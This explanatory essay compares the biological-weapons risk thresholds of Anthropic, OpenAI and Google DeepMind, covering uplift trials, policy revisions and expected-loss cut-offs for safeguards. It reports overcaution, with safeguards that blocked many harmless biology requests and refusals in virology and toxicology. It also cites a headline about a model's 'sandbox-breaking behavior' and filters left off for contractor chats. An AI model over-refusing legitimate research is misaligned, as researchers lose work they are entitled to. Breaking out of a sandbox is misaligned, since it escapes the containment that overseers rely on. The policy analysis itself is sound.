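Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the revision that Constantin reported in August 2026 doesn't seem to have appeared by December. Google DeepMind's dates from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still quoted it as current in July 2026.

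| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Severity | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep at least its ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A world with only the AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
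| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The tools of 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat | No release until it has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work itself | Not stated | A "highly dangerous" new threat, or a regulated one if the model works alone | Safeguards during development as well |
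| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger safety, security or governance measures |

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) includes filters that block dangerous conversations, controls on who can get exemptions from the filters, and protection against theft of the model's parameters.

Anthropic's non-novel threshold, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but none specifies how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Out of a million novices, 0.01% is 100 people.

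The companies also take their rivals' actions into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated as a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the ASL-3 protections are among the measures Anthropic promises regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway.

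### When five times the baseline is impossible

Turning vague wording into a number can produce a badly flawed threshold. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of acquisition plans, the control group scored 25% and the threshold was five times that, an apparently impossible 125%. Epoch AI found the origin of the fivefold multiplier unclear.

If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio is 1 divided by the control group's score. The next table shows the average score a group with the model would need to reach Anthropic's two limits of 2.8 and five times the control group's score. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times.

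| Control group's average | Needed for 2.8 times | Needed for 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 70% | 125% |
| 40% | 112% | 200% |

The better the control group does, the harder it is for any model to reach the threshold. Control groups may well improve over time as the information people can find online improves. A company can avoid the problem by running the control group first and checking that its threshold is achievable.

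The mistake probably did little harm in this case. The limit of 2.8 times was reachable, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards even though Claude Opus 4, at 63%, did not reach it.

A threshold's scale matters as much as its number. Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 percentage points, about half of the marks the control group had missed. If we treat the marks as chances of success and compare the odds, as Zhang and colleagues did in their desk trial, the odds ratio is 5.1. A company that had applied a "five times" threshold to the odds would have declared it crossed.

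A ratio also doesn't determine how much harm the company is prepared to accept, because that depends on how many deaths attacks would otherwise cause. If they would otherwise cause 2.5 expected deaths a year, 2.8 times as many successful attacks would cause 7. If they would otherwise cause 2,000, which is Righetti's central estimate, the total would be 5,600. In a passage Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world.

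### Acting without proof

Companies have mostly made their decisions without clear evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic added ASL-3 protections as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI treated it as High without "definitive evidence" |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind judged it below its threshold |
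| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic kept the precautions and judged it below the novel-weapons threshold |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI treated it as High and used tests to rule out Critical |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic judged it below the novel-weapons threshold but added protections against novel weapons anyway |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic again judged it below the novel-weapons threshold |

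Anthropic acted in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. OpenAI used the same reasoning for cyber attacks in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached the Critical level. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, and it lets a company add safeguards without settling whether the model is dangerous.

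Anthropic based its original policy on what it calls if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. The 2026 policy keeps the thresholds but no longer names the tests for whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about those tests. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

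Two months after that change, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 showed that the remaining wording was hard to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the non-novel threshold. At the time, the novel-weapons threshold covered significant help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic acknowledged that, at face value, this wording described help that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave. But it considered that reading too literal, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and expected to revise the text.

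Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model now crosses the threshold if it can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon without the help of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The revision raised the amount of help a model must provide but lowered the potential damage required from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

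The timing looks bad because Anthropic changed the rule soon after conceding that its models met a literal reading of it. In June, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but was still below the new threshold. The new wording is better in one respect, though, because researchers could base an experiment on it. They could give some teams the model and others a leading specialist, set both a harmless design problem, and see whether the teams with the model do as well.

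The November results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, came from a different kind of exercise. Teams used the model to write research reports, including some on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

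At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, so the model may have made the work about seven times faster. That would matter to a company with a deadline, but an attacker without the model would need only a few more weeks. The speedup is therefore weak evidence that the model can replace a rare specialist, and the low feasibility scores suggest that it can't yet. Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable, and thezvi agrees with it but wants to know what higher number would have changed it.

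### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for fixed triggers is that they make it harder for a company to reinterpret an inconvenient result. Epoch AI notes that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because safeguards slow them down. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that a policy built on flexibility and "strong argument" ultimately depends on trusting the company, especially as it can change the text whenever it likes.

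A fixed trigger also gives outsiders a figure to check, which they did not have for biology. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Because the estimate was published, thezvi could object that 32 of 100 versions of the calculation reached two or more. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

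Anterola and colleagues give an example from cyber attacks. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber attacks and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so no rule required the company to restrict the model. It could still choose to do so.

The argument for judgement is that nobody yet knows which test result should be decisive. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that a single test can settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and says it is unclear what combination of evidence would. A fixed trigger can also be wrong without anyone noticing until it matters, as happened with Anthropic's impossible 125%. If Anthropic had followed its 2.8 limit mechanically, it would have released Opus 4 without the stronger protections.

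Judgement worked well in that case because Anthropic used it to be more careful than its rule required. A policy could preserve that freedom by letting staff add safeguards before a preset trigger is crossed. Crossing the trigger would always require the safeguards, and removing them would require published reasons and an outside review. Amazon's rule for what counts as a material difference shows that a company can set detailed criteria in advance, although that rule is probably too demanding.

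Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing a biological threshold doesn't trigger this review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one. OpenAI has also moved towards written arguments. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new "safety cases" and requires a safety review before each move from research to staff use and then to public release.

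### What a wrong decision costs

A developer can mistakenly restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one without enough protection. The second mistake is usually far worse, so the developer should act even when danger is unlikely.

Suppose adding safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 100, and the safeguards fully prevent that larger loss. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, the expected loss is 100p without safeguards and 1 with them. The developer should therefore add safeguards when 100p is greater than 1, or when p exceeds 1%.

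Real safeguards don't prevent every loss, and they also get in the way of legitimate research. With both included, the developer should act when

> p > (cost to the developer + cost to research) ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented)

| Invented assumptions | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Safeguards cost 1 and prevent all of a loss of 100 | 1% |
| They prevent only half of the loss | 2% |
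| They prevent all of it but also cost researchers 4 | 5% |
| They prevent half of it and cost researchers 4 | 10% |

The cut-off affects whether a test is worth running. In the earlier invented example of a rule-out test, the chance that a model was dangerous started at 20%, fell to 2% if the model failed and rose to 37% if it passed. With a cut-off of 1%, the developer should add safeguards in either case, so the test can't change the decision. With a cut-off of 5%, a fail would justify leaving the safeguards out. But if weak elicitation meant the chance after a fail was really 10%, leaving them out would be a mistake.

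Safeguards fall short in practice partly because companies don't always switch them on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons didn't cover about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The contractors may not have asked for anything dangerous, but an estimate based only on how well the filters work when they are on would have overstated the protection across the whole system.

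Safeguards also substantially hinder research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% because it was blocking too many harmless ones. The model still refused work in areas such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic claims that the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks hindered researchers without preventing any harm.

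Anthropic also tries to make each block less disruptive. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead, and life-science organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. In the formula, both measures reduce the harm to research, so keeping safeguards is justified even when the probability of danger is lower. But the measures may also make the safeguards less protective if the older model is still useful to an attacker or the checks on organisations are weak.

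The formula includes everyone's losses, but the company would bear only some of them. If it paid for only a tenth of the damage and ignored the rest, its threshold in the simplest case would rise from 1% to 10%. This is a good reason not to leave the choice of threshold entirely to the company that wants to sell the model.

The size of the loss is also a guess. If the loss from a dangerous release were 1,000 instead of 100, the cut-off in the simplest case would fall to 0.1%. Two people who agree about the test results could still disagree about the safeguards if one is thinking of a small outbreak and the other of a pandemic.

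### Warning levels below the main threshold

A developer usually has more than two options. The next invented example adds a narrow filter that blocks only the most dangerous requests.

| Response | Cost to developer and research | Share of a loss of 100 prevented | Cheapest overall when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0% | below about 2% |
| Narrow filter | 1.5 | 70% | about 2% to 14% |
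| Broad filter | 5 | 95% | above 14% |

Choosing among three responses requires two cut-offs. A company that used only the higher cut-off would do nothing at a 10% chance of danger, even though a narrow filter would be well worth having.

Several companies already use such steps. According to wording the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025, Microsoft's Medium level covers "some assistance" to an expert developing a known threat. Its High level includes meaningful help to someone with moderate skills, and its Critical level includes making a known threat much easier to develop for someone with little skill. These levels still describe a person's ability to develop a weapon, which nobody can ethically test directly.

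This favours the conclusion that a model is below the threshold, because a company needs evidence about the whole pathway to show that the model has crossed it, but can conclude that it hasn't from one missing stage. Warning levels could reduce this bias if they applied to separate obstacles that researchers can measure, for example by recording how often novices choose the right materials for a harmless cloning task, how long they take, or how often an expert has to correct the model.

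Forecasts about a repeat of the Active Site trial could be a starting point for setting a threshold. The median forecaster would put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.7% a year if 25% of novices with models succeeded (about 19 in a group of 77) and 5% of those without did. A company could announce now that, if a trial produced this result, it would restrict advice on the relevant laboratory work until it had investigated further.

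More warning levels also mean more false alarms. If a company ran five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. That is acceptable if the first response is a larger trial or closer monitoring, but not if it is a halt to development. A warning level with no planned response would be little use, since a company could cross it and continue as before.

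### Why 50 deaths is not a test score

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define the harm they cover as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm has to come from a single incident.

Companies treat these legal definitions separately from their own thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The benchmark for its novel-weapons threshold is COVID-19, which killed millions. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California's law, but COVID-19 killed tens of thousands of times as many. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe, while keeping its Preparedness Framework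 as the foundation.

The legal level of 50 deaths measures an incident's severity, not its likelihood, so a developer can't convert it into a pass mark. Suppose a regulator required the yearly chance of an attack above that level to stay below 1 in 10,000. If people made ten attempts a year, each could have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With 100 attempts, the limit would be about 1 in a million. The developer would then need to know what score on, say, the Virology Capabilities Test corresponds to that chance, and nobody has reliable data on this.

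The 50-death threshold only determines which attacks count in this calculation. Raising it to 500 might hardly change the result for a contagious virus, because an outbreak that kills 50 people could easily kill many more.

Comparing 50 deaths with an annual average would also be a mistake. In the earlier invented example, an attack that kills 1,000 people about once every 400 years causes an average of 2.5 deaths a year. That is far below 50, but a single attack would kill 20 times as many people as the legal level. Neither law's definition includes an acceptable probability, so someone would have to choose one before deriving a test score from either law.
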